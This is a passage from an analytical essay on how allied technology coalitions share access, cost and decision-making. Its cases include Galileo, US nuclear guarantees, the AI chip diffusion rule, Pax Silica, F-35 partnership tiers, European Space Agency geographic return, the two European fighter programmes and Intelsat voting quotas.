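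Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system, is harder to explain because the American alternative was free. The US military runs GPS and lets anyone receive the civilian signal. Until May 2000 it deliberately made that signal less accurate, and it kept the ability to deny it in particular regions. In the late 1990s the European Commission explored a joint system, but the Americans would not share control of GPS. European governments worried about making air traffic control, banking and emergency services depend on a signal that a foreign military could switch off, and they wanted a share of the equipment market. They approved Galileo's development in 2002.

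Galileo cost much more than planned. Early estimates put development and deployment at a little over €3 billion, much of it to come from private investors. The investors' consortium collapsed in 2007, and the EU took over the funding. It budgeted about €3.4 billion for satellite navigation in 2007 to 2013 and about €7 billion for 2014 to 2020. Galileo began offering initial services in December 2016, about 15 years after governments approved it. For ordinary users, it duplicates GPS, which they already had.

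European governments paid for Galileo because they put a high value on the rare case in which access to GPS would fail, and because the money went to European firms. In the three-option model it looks like a bad purchase, since GPS customers almost always had access. The project also gave Europe some influence over the United States, which at first opposed it. Europe still had no say in how GPS was run, but it could now negotiate over how the two systems would work side by side. In 2004 the two sides agreed to make their civilian signals compatible, and Europe changed the planned frequencies of its encrypted signal so that US forces could jam it in wartime without jamming their own.

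Britain had helped pay for Galileo and had a vote in it as an EU member. British firms had built much of its equipment, including parts of the Public Regulated Service, an encrypted signal for governments and armed forces. As Britain prepared to leave the EU, the Commission was willing to negotiate British access to that signal but, under rules Britain had helped write, would not let a non-member help design the service or manage its security. Theresa May's government said it could not let British forces rely on a system whose workings they could not verify. In August 2018 it set aside £92 million to plan a British system, estimated to cost £3 billion to £5 billion in total.

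In September 2020 the government dropped the plan and began looking at cheaper options. British forces still had access to GPS's encrypted military signal, though Britain has no vote over GPS either. May's objection to Galileo therefore applied to GPS too, but decades of close military cooperation with the United States made the risk seem tolerable. Once the government saw the price, it cared more about dependable access than about a role in design and security. It might have decided differently if it could have split the cost among more than twenty countries, as the EU had.

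### What the statistics can show

These cases are few, and historians are more likely to remember the allies that built something than those that quietly gave up. Nuclear weapons provide a larger sample. Since 1945 the United States has promised to defend many countries, with nuclear weapons if necessary, and researchers have studied whether such guarantees make allies less likely to seek nuclear weapons of their own.

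*Article Review 50* (Miller 2016) cites a count in which 12 of 27 American clients explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War despite American protection. They included South Korea, Taiwan, France, Britain and West Germany, all of which hosted large numbers of American troops and American nuclear weapons.

Bleek and Lorber's *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (2014) is the best-known statistical defence of guarantees. They combine a statistical analysis of many countries with a case study of South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s. They conclude that guarantees significantly reduce recipients' inclination to seek nuclear weapons, as American policy makers had long assumed.

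Dan Reiter's *Security Commitments and Nuclear Proliferation*, also from 2014, distinguishes three kinds of security commitment. He found strong evidence that foreign nuclear weapons stationed on a country's territory reduce its motive to build its own, very limited evidence that alliances do, and no evidence that foreign troops do. He suggests that security commitments reduce the fear of abandonment but can increase the fear of entrapment, the risk that an ally will drag the country into a war it wants to avoid. A threatened state may therefore refuse some kinds of protection, including stationed nuclear weapons.

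His result on troops is hard to reconcile with the histories. South Korea explored and then began a weapons programme after the United States announced in 1970, with hardly any consultation, that it would withdraw some of its troops. Perhaps the sudden loss of troops frightens allies more than their steady presence reassures them. If so, comparing countries with and without troops could miss the effect of a withdrawal.

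Later work has made the overall picture less certain. The political scientist Mark Bell tested how well the standard statistical explanations of proliferation hold up and found that alliances were only weakly related to it. Part of the trouble is the data, because researchers disagree about when a government has merely "explored" the nuclear option and when it has "pursued" it. Some datasets count Indonesia because of what its leaders said in the 1960s, but leave out West Germany and Japan, which built facilities for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. Sukin points out that many studies treat a formal defence pact as evidence of a nuclear guarantee. But the standard list of pacts excludes the American treaty with South Korea, which has a nuclear guarantee, while some studies include American pacts with Latin American countries that carried no such guarantee.

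### Who gets a guarantee

Selection is a deeper problem, because governments do not give security guarantees at random. States with guarantees differ from those without them in ways that also affect their interest in nuclear weapons, which can bias comparisons between the two groups in either direction.

Suppose 40 of 100 states face a dangerous neighbour. Half of these threatened states would seek nuclear weapons without a security guarantee, but only 30 percent would with one. The 60 safe states never seek them. One state, the patron, guarantees the security of 30 threatened states and 10 safe ones. Nine of its 40 clients (22.5 percent) then seek weapons, compared with five of the 60 states without a guarantee (about 8 percent). The guarantee makes threatened states less likely to seek weapons, yet clients are still nearly three times as likely to seek them as other states, because most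 clients are threatened.

A careful researcher would compare only threatened states and find 30 percent against 50. But that comparison depends on measuring threat well, and it shrinks the comparison group to ten countries.

Controlling for threat does not correct the opposite bias. Suppose guarantees have no effect, and 20 of the 40 threatened states will seek weapons regardless. A patron that protects only states it trusts to stay non-nuclear might cover 20, two of which are secretly planning a bomb. Then 10 percent of its clients seek weapons, compared with 90 percent of the other threatened states. The guarantee looks extremely effective, although it went mostly to states that had already decided against weapons.

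It is hard to say which bias is larger in practice. *Nuclear Strategy, Nonproliferation, and the Causes of Foreign Nuclear Deployments* (2014) provides some evidence on stationed weapons. Fuhrmann and Sechser examined deployments between 1945 and 2000 and found that nuclear powers placed weapons abroad mainly to protect allies and project military power, and that preventing proliferation played little role. If the weapons went mostly to threatened allies, the first bias should have hidden some of their effect, which makes Reiter's strong result more believable. The second bias is still possible, since a government may be more willing to station weapons with an ally it already trusts.

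Phillips argues in *Securing guarantees* that proliferation can shape the commitments great powers make, as well as the other way round. An ally may start a nuclear programme and get a better guarantee because of it. The British agreement of 1958 fits this pattern. If a dataset recorded only that Britain had nuclear weapons and close ties with Washington, a reader might conclude that the ties had failed to prevent the weapons.

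Allied debates today are hard to interpret for the same reason. Dalton (2026) observes that many of the states most likely to seek nuclear weapons are now under American protection, and lists Germany, Japan, Poland and South Korea among those with some public debate about it. This could mean that guarantees have stopped working, or that the United States protects countries with dangerous neighbours, which have the most reason to want a bomb.

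### Guarantees with threats attached

*Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (Gerzhoy, 2015) offers a different explanation of why so many protected allies began nuclear programmes and so few finished them. Gerzhoy argues from West Germany's behaviour between 1954 and 1969 that a patron may have to threaten to withdraw protection if an ally's programme continues, as well as promise to maintain protection if it stops. In his account, an ally in a dangerous place can never be sure of its patron's future intentions, however strong the promise looks, so it will want its own weapons as insurance. The threat works when the ally depends heavily on the patron's forces.

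West Germany is a good test because it already had nearly everything an ally could ask for. Miller notes that it had a treaty, hundreds of thousands of American troops, American nuclear weapons on its soil, and soldiers with physical access to those weapons. It was still interested enough in the bomb to join a short-lived plan with France and Italy to develop nuclear weapons together. This fits poorly with *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* (Monteiro and Debs, 2014), which argues that only very powerful states and weak states without ironclad guarantees decide that they need the bomb.

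Threatening to abandon allies might be expected to backfire, since fear of abandonment is what makes them want the bomb. Gerzhoy's answer is that an ally can avoid the punishment by complying. A survey of 110 foreign policy experts and officials in sixteen European NATO countries, conducted between November 2023 and March 2024, offers some evidence for this. On a scale from 1 to 5, their support for a national nuclear weapon averaged 1.9 at first, 2.35 if the United States abandoned their country unconditionally, and 2.18 if it threatened to do so unless their country spent more on defence. A threat that the ally can avoid by complying therefore seems to do less damage than unconditional abandonment, but it still does some. However, the demand in the survey was for higher spending, and a demand to give up a nuclear programme might provoke a different reaction. Korda (2018) reaches the compatible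 conclusion from historical cases that relying on guarantees alone, or on threats alone, is likely to encourage an ally to keep its nuclear options open.

It is less clear that threats decided the German case. Bonn signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, soon after a new government under Willy Brandt took office, and domestic politics may explain the decision better than American pressure. South Korea did cancel its programme under pressure in the 1970s, but it depended on the United States for much more than troops, and its breaches of nuclear safeguards continued into the early 1980s. American leverage over South Korea may have come from trade and technology. A state that supplies most of a technology has that kind of leverage over its partners even if it has no soldiers on their territory.

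### A say, as distinct from protection

None of these studies was designed to test whether a governing role makes a difference. They record whether an ally has a treaty, troops or foreign weapons, and a treaty counts the same whether it gives the ally a veto or an annual briefing. The cases do let readers roughly separate access or protection from a say in decisions.

| Case | Access or protection available | Say on offer | What the ally did |
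|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1943 | A place in the American project | Veto over use, seats on a committee | Merged its effort for the war |
| Britain, 1949 | American-made bombs | None over American use | Kept its programme |
| Europe and GPS, around 2000 | Free civilian signal | None | Built Galileo |
| Britain and Galileo, 2018 to 2020 | Negotiable, with American GPS as a substitute | None in design or security | Planned its own system, then cancelled it |

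Only one ally in the table was offered a real say, and it was also the only one to merge its own effort into the leading state's. But it was fighting a world war at the time, and one case would not be enough to show that offering a say leads allies to do this. The last two rows show that allies with dependable access but no say can make opposite choices, and the cost to each country seems to explain much of the difference.

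Narang's study of how alliances between nuclear powers and non-nuclear clients are designed comes closest to a statistical test. Clients in more precise and more institutionalised alliances spent less on defence and were less likely to pursue a nuclear weapon. A more institutionalised alliance may give the client more opportunities to influence decisions, but it also makes the promise of protection more believable, and governments may build the most elaborate institutions with partners they already trust. The result therefore can't be attributed to influence alone. Reiter's finding about stationed weapons is ambiguous for the same reason. In several NATO countries, the host's own forces would have delivered the American bombs, which gave the host some physical control over their use as well as better protection.

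West Germany provides the best evidence that having a say matters separately from being protected. Its protection changed little in the mid-1960s, but the Johnson administration abandoned the Multilateral Force, a proposed fleet of nuclear-armed ships under joint allied control, and Bonn began to show interest in nuclear weapons again. Miller infers that the promise of shared control had been a crucial part of American reassurance, on top of troops and consultation. Yet West Germany later signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty without getting shared control. By then it had a seat in NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, which gives European allies insight into American nuclear planning and a chance to be consulted, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes* (2026). The seat was much less than West Germany had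 wanted, and it is hard to know how much it contributed to the decision to sign.

South Korea has followed a similar path more recently. In January 2023 President Yoon Suk-yeol spoke publicly about his country's capacity to build nuclear weapons. In April the two governments issued the Washington Declaration, which created a group for consulting on nuclear planning but left the decision to use the weapons with the American president. The declaration also promised more visible visits by American forces, so here too the ally was offered both a say and protection. CSIS's *Friendly Proliferation* finds that the South Korean debate has been more restrained since then but remains active.

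The case for a separate effect is strongest where the ally fears what its protector might do. More troops or a firmer promise cannot reassure an ally worried about being drawn into a nuclear war, and may alarm it. Sukin tested this in a 2021 survey of 1,233 people in Britain. Participants read about a Russian attack on a NATO country and were told whether an American response was likely and whether it would be nuclear. Further investment in British nuclear weapons had the approval of 36 percent of those told that a nuclear response was likely, 33 percent of those told that a nuclear response was unlikely, and 30 percent of those told that a conventional response was likely.

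So belief in American nuclear protection did not reduce the wish for British weapons, and may have increased it. The differences are small, and the key estimate is statistically significant at the 5 percent level only after Sukin adjusts for the participants' backgrounds and foreign policy views. Britain also already has nuclear weapons, and its voters might answer differently if it had none. The result is stronger evidence against the idea that protection always reduces the desire for independent weapons than for the claim that it increases that desire.

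Sukin writes that an anxious ally can try to restrain its protector through high-level talks, consultation in a crisis, or a dual-key launch system. The protector is more likely to reject the measures that would bind it. This selection problem is worse than the one affecting guarantees, because allies have seldom held a binding say over a technology the leading state could use alone. Britain's veto over the American bomb is a rare example, and Congress wanted to end it as soon as it found out.

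## Who is admitted, what members pay and what they receive

The three governments on the wartime atomic committee kept its work secret from most of Congress for years, which a larger group could hardly have done. The small membership did not protect the bomb's design, however, because Klaus Fuchs, who came to America with the British team, passed it to the Soviet Union. The three governments also depended on the Belgian Congo for much of their uranium, so in 1944 Britain and the United States made a separate agreement with Belgium. Belgium promised to sell them ore and received a claim to share in any commercial use of atomic energy, but it got no seat on the committee and no say over the bomb.

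That was an early two-tier arrangement, and the reasons for it still apply. A small group decides faster and has fewer places where secrets can leak, but a larger one leaves fewer suppliers outside, and governments are more likely to accept its rules as legitimate if they had a chance to join.

The first two effects are easy to quantify. Suppose all members must agree to a proposal, each agrees 95 percent of the time, and each has a 2 percent chance of a serious leak in any year.

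| Members | Chance that all agree | Chance of at least one leak in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 70% | 13% |
| 10 | 60% | 18% |
| 25 | 28% | 40% |

Agreement is more likely than the table suggests, because governments do not decide independently and many allies will follow the leading state. Security risk also depends on who the members are, since a single member with poor security can be a bigger risk than ten careful ones. Still, adding members generally makes agreement harder and leaks more likely, which explains why the founders of a regime are usually wary of admitting a twentieth member.

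How much a regime gains from adding members depends much more on who they are than on how many join. An eighth member adds little to a denial regime if the first seven make everything that an adversary needs, and twenty members without factories cannot replace one missing supplier.

Dividing members into tiers is an attempt to combine the advantages of a small group with those of a large one. An inner group makes the sensitive decisions and shares secrets among its members, while an outer group accepts lighter duties in return for smaller benefits. This works only if the outer members receive enough to keep their promises and the states whose cooperation matters most accept the tier they are given.

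### Tiers by American decree

In January 2025, in its last week in office, the Biden administration unilaterally published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which sorted every country into one of three groups according to how freely it could buy advanced AI chips. The United States and 18 close partners could buy them almost freely. About two dozen countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia, could get almost none. Every other country was limited to roughly 50,000 advanced chips over three years, not counting small orders and sales to companies that had passed an American security review.

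A middle-tier government that signed an agreement with Washington on export controls and technology security could double its ceiling. Cloud companies from the top tier could also build data centres in middle-tier countries without these counting towards the ceilings, provided they kept at least three quarters of their AI computing power in the top tier and put no more than 7 percent in any one middle-tier country. The rule therefore tried to influence where large data centres would be, as well as who could own them.

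Most of the trouble came from how the rule sorted countries into tiers. Ten of the 27 members of the European Union were in the top tier, and the other 17, among them Poland, Portugal, Austria and the Baltic states, were in the middle. This created a trade barrier inside a market where goods otherwise move freely. Poland was in the middle tier even though it was spending a larger share of its national income on defence than any other NATO member. Israel and Singapore were in the middle tier too. These governments had no vote on the list, and the Commerce Department asked for comments only when it published the rule.

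The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it. The Commerce Department said that the rule would have hurt relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". It also objected to the burden on American companies, and Nvidia, which sells most of the chips, had campaigned hard against the rule. So allied resentment may not have been decisive. Still, a country can resent being put in a lower tier even if it loses nothing by it. Few of the middle-tier countries in the EU were likely to buy 50,000 advanced chips by 2027. Their governments mainly objected to the public ranking and the uncertainty it would create for investors.

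### Pax Silica

Seven months later the United States began to assemble Pax Silica (roughly, "silicon peace"), a coalition that countries join by signing a declaration. It is a State Department initiative on the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, designed it. The United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea signed the founding declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025). Israel and Singapore had been second-tier countries in January.

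The declaration is about a page long. The signatories "encourage efforts to partner" on everything from software to mineral refining, "seek" trusted information networks, and intend to take complementary actions "as appropriate" against unfair trade practices. They understand the importance of cooperating on the enforcement of "our respective policies", which leaves each government in charge of its own export controls. They come closest to a promise when they undertake to "endeavour" to give trusted partners access to the "full stack" of AI technology. The declaration has no procedure for a state to join, leave or object. The Australian copy has the signatories "cooperating on investment security", while the copy that Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published with its *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025) has them "enhancing" it. Lawyers would have had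 to resolve this difference in a treaty, but it hardly matters in a statement of intentions.

Membership grew quickly. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates signed in January 2026. Later that month, in remarks published by the Hudson Institute, Helberg described a coalition of "capable partners" and said that the United States was talking to others with "unique capabilities". India joined on 20 February (Hindustan Times, *US Under Secretary Helberg to visit India to advance Pax Silica*). The largest group joined at a summit in Washington in late June. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) lists the Netherlands, Germany, Greece and the European Commission as new signatories, with Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama about to sign. The Commission signed on behalf of the whole EU, according to its *Commission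 signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), so several countries now belong both directly and through the EU.

Pax Silica had 25 signatories by August, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, a timeline by ITIF, a Washington technology policy institute. Other counts range from 22 to 26, probably because some governments announced that they would join before they signed and authors differ on whether to count the EU and Taiwan.

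At the June summit, 35 governments also signed the Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, which is looser than the declaration and mostly concerns regulation. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) summarises its commitments as pro-innovation rules for AI, joint research on energy and minerals, cooperation on chip supply chains, easier cross-border investment, and a promise to explore exporting AI systems together. A government can sign the statement without joining Pax Silica, as Bahrain did.

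The inner ring formed on 15 November 2026, when ten states signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity at what the State Department called a Founders Retreat. The ten were the seven original signatories plus Qatar, the Emirates and India.

### What the ten agreed to

The full text, which Tulsa Today reprints with the State Department's announcement, mainly defines two terms. "Sensitive technologies" are goods, software, materials and knowledge essential to AI supply chains whose theft, illicit transfer or acquisition by hostile actors would give those actors a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage over the participants. The definition also covers technologies whose misuse or unauthorised transfer could pose significant security risks. "Critical infrastructure" means the ports, networks, energy systems and digital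 platforms on which those supply chains depend. (The text says "super intelligence" where most people would say AI. The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains* explains that Trump renamed the technology by executive order, and a footnote records that some participants still use the old name.)

A shared definition is useful because governments need to agree on what counts as sensitive before they can agree on what to protect. This one covers the means of production as well as the product, so it would include chipmaking machines. But it has no list of items or hostile actors, and no procedure for identifying such actors. Each signatory can also decide for itself what words such as "meaningful" and "undue" mean. Israel and Qatar can therefore both sign it without agreeing on any buyer they would refuse.

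The ten also resolved to set up working groups. The text does not specify them, but the State Department's announcement lists five proposed groups, on innovation policy, the use of AI in important sectors, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and the security of AI itself. Participants discussed what the groups could deliver over the next six months, according to *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026), a report by WAM, the Emirati state news agency. Helberg had promised working groups in January, ten months before the resolution.

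The declaration has no voting rule, budget or procedure for settling disputes. Neither it nor the founding declaration creates a secretariat, and the State Department convenes the meetings. On the scale of governing roles from being informed to holding a key, a signatory is somewhere near being consulted. Even that depends on American practice, because neither text requires the United States to consult anyone before it acts.

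The inner ring's membership is also strange for a group concerned with chips. The Netherlands, home of ASML, signed the founding declaration in June but is not among the ten. Germany, whose firms make the mirrors and lasers for ASML's best machines, and Taiwan are also missing. The ten are the earliest members. Seniority is easy to defend because no country has to be told it is less trusted, and it avoids the quarrel that the diffusion rule started, but it is a poor way to choose a group to decide what to keep from China. If the working groups ever reach that subject, they will have to bring in the Dutch and the Taiwanese or leave the hardest questions to bilateral talks.

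Another grade may be added. In June, American officials described India as a potential "comprehensive partner", according to IANS's *India a key tech partner, says US official after Pax Silica launch* (2026), but it is unclear what such a partner would receive.

Helberg argues that a new body is needed because the existing ones are unsuited to the task. Brussels Report's *EU joins US-led Pax Silica initiative* (2026) quotes him telling the Financial Times that no other grouping is "purpose-built to manage the AI economy". His claim has some merit, since the G7 excludes Taiwan and Korea, with their chip factories, and the G20 includes China. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the ten "an exclusive small circle" that politicises the supply chain, though Beijing would probably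 object to any effective version of the coalition. Jeffrey Bean considers Pax Silica the best available vehicle for American technology leadership, but he reports in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that critics find it non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out Mexico and also Canada, which was in the top tier in January 2025.

### A cheap ticket

Members of Pax Silica pay no dues. The only public money so far is American, and much of it is only planned. In March 2026 the State Department announced that it meant to put $250 million of foreign assistance into a Pax Silica Fund and would work with Congress to get it. Bureaucracy Times, a small online outlet, went through the spending records for *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) and could not establish that any of the money had been appropriated or spent by mid-November. The department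 also offered up to $50 million for Pax Pass, a system for verifying cargoes of AI hardware and speeding them through ports, starting in Panama. It invited applications in August and closed the competition eight days later. The outlet found no confirmed winner, and the official listing gave the programme's estimated total funding as zero.

Members can also expect a share in new industrial sites and a training scheme with Stanford University. The most advanced of these plans is a 4,000-acre industrial zone in the Philippines. Manila and Washington had not signed the agreement for it by mid-November, but both hoped to do so before the end of the year, according to *Pax Silica debate a 'straw man'?* (2026), a report in the Philippine Star. Angelo Kairos dela Cruz, a critic of the project who runs a climate and energy policy group in Manila, says in the report that nobody has explained who will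 own the land, the data or the chips made there. He expects his country to end up controlling only the raw materials and the labour. He is right to ask about ownership, because a host with no share in the plant has little to bargain with once it is running.

Most governments want an American AI coalition to give them dependable access to American AI, but the record on this is poor. In June 2026, the month of the summit, the Commerce Department made the American company Anthropic cut off access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for "any foreign national, whether inside the US or ...". The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) reports the order and a State Department reply that promoting American technology and protecting it "are not mutually exclusive". As worded, the order covered the citizens of every other member, and the coalition's promise to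 "endeavor" to provide access did not prevent it.

In the terms of the earlier model, the price of a seat, s, is close to zero, and so far a seat seems to add little to the reliability of access. This would explain the coalition's rapid growth. A government that risks almost nothing by signing does not need to expect much in return, and it may do better if it is already a member when benefits are handed out later. The weakness of this arrangement will show when the coalition first asks its members for something expensive, such as giving up sales.

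### The F-35's price list

The F-35 fighter programme, by contrast, charged allies for each level of partnership. When development began in 2001, the United States offered three levels. Britain paid about $2 billion for the only place at Level I. Italy paid about $1 billion and the Netherlands $800 million for Level II. Turkey, Australia, Norway, Denmark and Canada joined at Level III for between $100 million and $175 million each.

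Partners at a higher level had more influence over what the aircraft had to do. Britain helped choose the winning contractor and significantly influenced the requirements, including those for the version that can land vertically, which the Royal Navy needed. It had about ten people in the American programme office, while most Level III partners had one. In the previous phase, the programme had called its lower grades "associate" and "informed" partners, and the informed partners mainly received information rather than influence. A country's level also affected its place in the queue for aircraft and its firms' chances of winning work.

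These prices were small compared with the total cost of the F-35. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, put the cost of the American acquisition at $395.7 billion in 2012. Development accounted for $55.2 billion of that, and most of the rest was for building some 2,400 aircraft. Belfield gives $400 billion as the cost of initial research and development alone, but that looks like a figure for the whole American acquisition. In 2024 GAO reported an estimate of $1.58 trillion for keeping the American fleet flying over its lifetime, up from $1.1 trillion in 2018.

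The eight partners together contributed roughly $5 billion, about 15 percent of the Pentagon's initial estimate of the development cost and about 9 percent of the cost as it stood in 2012. GAO warned in 2003 that the United States might have to carry any overruns alone, because the partners were not obliged to share them, and this is largely what happened. It fits the pattern Olson and Zeckhauser described, in which the largest ally bears a disproportionate share of the cost, although here the small allies also received a private benefit.

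The benefit to partners in the F-35 programme was work for their firms. The partners broke with European custom by agreeing not to demand guaranteed contracts in proportion to their payments. Instead, their firms could bid, and the best bid was supposed to win. Britain did very well, and its firms make about 15 percent by value of every F-35, including those sold to other countries. Norway and Denmark complained early on that they were getting too little work, and the main contractor, Lockheed Martin, began to direct some packages to particular countries as long as their prices were competitive. This relaxed the original rule, although it held up better than one might expect.

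The right to bid for contracts kept Canada in the F-35 partnership even after Justin Trudeau won the 2015 election promising not to buy the aircraft. His government went on paying Canada's annual share because the contracts that Canadian firms had won were worth several times what Canada had paid in. It ordered 88 F-35s in January 2023.

Payment bought less security than influence, as Turkey found. In July 2019 the United States expelled it for taking delivery of a Russian air defence system, which American officials feared would collect data on the F-35. Turkey had ordered 100 aircraft, made about a thousand different parts, and says that it had paid $1.4 billion. It had no vote that could stop the decision. Such expulsions are rare, as Koremenos and colleagues noted, but the Pentagon could replace Turkish parts, at a cost of several hundred million dollars and with some delay, so Turkey's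 work did not protect it. (ASML would be harder to replace.)

A country's tier also did not always determine how soon it received aircraft. Israel was never one of the eight partners, but it received its first F-35 in December 2016, years before Denmark, which was a partner. This was partly because Denmark did not choose the aircraft until that summer. Even so, a customer with a firm order and strong political support in Washington could do as well as a junior partner, and Israel even got permission to install its own electronics.

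### Who gets the work

Most European programmes award contracts to each country in proportion to its contribution, a custom called geographic return, or *juste retour*, which the F-35 partners gave up. The European Space Agency, which is separate from the EU and has 23 member states, applies it through a formula. The agency divides a country's share of the contracts, weighted by technological interest, by its share of the contributions to get a return coefficient. A country that pays 5 percent of the contributions and gets 4 percent of the weighted work has a coefficient of 0.8. The agency's convention treats 1 as the ideal, and if a country falls too far below it, the agency steers contracts to that country until the balance improves.

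The European Space Agency's geographic return rule raises costs. An engineer who could buy a valve from the best supplier in Europe may have to buy it from the best supplier in a country that is owed work. Firms set up subsidiaries in such countries, and several countries maintain the same skill. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness blamed geographic return for fragmented supply chains and needless duplication, and recommended phasing it out. Ariane 6, the agency's newest large rocket, has suppliers in 13 countries, an arrangement that a company starting from nothing would not have chosen. It first flew in July 2024, four years late, and governments have agreed to support it with up to €340 million a year. Not all of this is due to dividing the work, since the pandemic and ordinary engineering problems also delayed the rocket.

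Governments keep funding the European Space Agency despite the extra cost of geographic return, the rule that gives each member's firms contracts roughly in proportion to what the member pays. In November 2025 they pledged a record €22.1 billion for the next few years, most of it for programmes they were free to refuse. An invented example shows why a leading state might accept the extra cost. A project costs 100 if the cheapest bids win, and the leading state's firms would win all the contracts. The leading state asks four small allies for 10 each, but each values the finished system at 7, so they all decline and the leading state pays the full 100. Geographic return raises the cost to 115, but each ally now gets 10 in contracts for the 10 it pays. It values the jobs and skills from those contracts at 4, so it comes out ahead by 1 and joins. The leading state then pays 75, which saves it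 25. Its firms lose 25 in contracts, which it values at 10 on the same scale, so it is better off by 15 even though the project costs 15 more.

With these numbers the leading state gains from the bargain until the extra cost reaches 40. The calculation changes if the allies want the product badly enough to pay without the contracts, as the F-35 partners largely did, or if time matters more than money. With a technology that goes out of date in two years, the leading state could lose more from a delay while officials balance coefficients than it gains from all the contributions.

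Galileo is the closest test of awarding contracts on price and quality, because the EU does not apply geographic return to its own spending. In January 2010 OHB, a medium-sized firm from Bremen, beat the much larger Astrium to a €566 million order for the first 14 operational satellites. Competition probably saved money. But in 2021 the Commission gave the second generation to Thales Alenia Space in Italy and Airbus in Germany, and OHB challenged the decision in court. Firms that lose such a competition get no work in return for their governments' contributions.

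The EU anticipated this in its 2008 rules for Galileo, which split the system into six packages, allowed no company to lead more than two of them, and required the main contractors to subcontract at least 40 percent of the work to outside firms by competition. These rules spread contracts among companies without guaranteeing any country a share. The space agency has been trying a different approach, which it calls fair contribution, in which firms compete first and each government's payment is then adjusted to what its firms have won, so a country whose firms lose pays less. This keeps the incentive to contribute and some of the competition, but the agency cannot be sure of its budget until the bidding is over.

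### Two fighters, two treaties

Europe is running, or trying to run, two programmes for a fighter to follow the present generation, and they handle these questions very differently.

Britain, Italy and Japan merged their plans in December 2022 as the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP), aiming to have aircraft in service by 2035. A year later they signed a treaty to create a joint government body for it. A steering committee of the three governments supervises an agency, which acts as a single customer. The agency deals with a single company, Edgewing, which BAE Systems, Leonardo and a Japanese firm set up in 2025 and own in equal thirds. The three countries also divided the headquarters and top posts among themselves. Both headquarters are in Britain, the agency's first chief executive was Japanese and the company's was Italian.

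Having a single customer body and a single contractor should leave ministers with fewer disputes to settle, but it does not make the aircraft cheap. In January 2026 the Italian defence ministry told parliament that Italy's share of development would cost €18.6 billion, three times the 2021 estimate. The founders' equal one-third shares also become harder to keep as other countries ask to join. Saudi Arabia has wanted to join since 2023 and would bring money and orders. Italy has been in favour, while Japan has worried about secrecy, exports and delay. Each founder has good reason to be cautious about a fourth member, since it would dilute a one-third share that is already expensive.

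The Future Combat Air System (FCAS), which France and Germany began in 2017 and Spain joined two years later, has no comparable body. The French procurement agency runs it for all three countries. The governments agreed to split the work into equal thirds and to have Dassault, the French maker of the Rafale, lead the work on the fighter. These two principles are hard to reconcile, because Dassault is responsible for the fighter but controls only a third of the work, while Airbus, which represents both Germany and Spain, has the rest. Éric Trappier, Dassault's chief executive, has complained for years that he cannot lead a project in which he has to negotiate over every supplier. German officials and unions reply that Germany is not paying billions to become a subcontractor.

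Both complaints have some merit. Dassault has designed complete fighters by itself for decades, and a chief designer has little authority if its partners can outvote it on the wing. But if Dassault chose all the suppliers, Germany would be buying a French aircraft and paying for its development. The governments missed their target of settling the matter by the end of 2025. In February 2026 the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, publicly questioned whether the two countries needed the same aircraft, since France wants one that can carry nuclear weapons and land on an aircraft carrier and Germany does not. Airbus said it could support a solution with two fighters.

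GCAP's treaty probably helps explain its better progress, but the three partners also started with more compatible needs. None of them wants a carrier aircraft from the programme, and none had a national champion that could credibly threaten to build the whole aircraft alone. Dassault can, which strengthens France's position in every negotiation and gives its partners reason to doubt that it will ever compromise. In 1985, France left the project that became the Eurofighter after a very similar dispute over leadership and a carrier version, and built the Rafale.

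## How votes are weighted and when a minority can block

France and Germany have argued about their fighter for years, partly because neither can outvote the other. A regime that runs a shared system can't wait that long, because it has to keep approving budgets, contracts and prices. It needs a rule for making decisions that some members oppose, and this rule determines how much influence an ally gets for its money.

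Intelsat, the consortium that built the first global system of communications satellites, makes it unusually easy to compare voting rules. Its founders wrote exact voting shares into a treaty in 1964, ran the system under them for more than eight years, and then replaced them with new ones.

### Four rules for the same members

The founding agreement, reprinted in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), named 19 states and gave each a quota, a percentage that set both its share of the costs and its number of votes. The United States had 61, Britain 8.4, France and West Germany 6.1 each, and Vatican City 0.05. The table compares how four possible rules would have affected these 19 founders.

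| Rule | The United States | The other 18 states |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Can block anything, but needs all the others to pass anything | Each can block anything |
| One state, one vote | Has one vote in 19 | Any ten of them can decide |
| Votes by quota, simple majority | Decides everything alone | Can neither pass nor block anything |
| Votes by quota, supermajority | Can block anything, but needs some allied votes | Can block if enough of them hold together |

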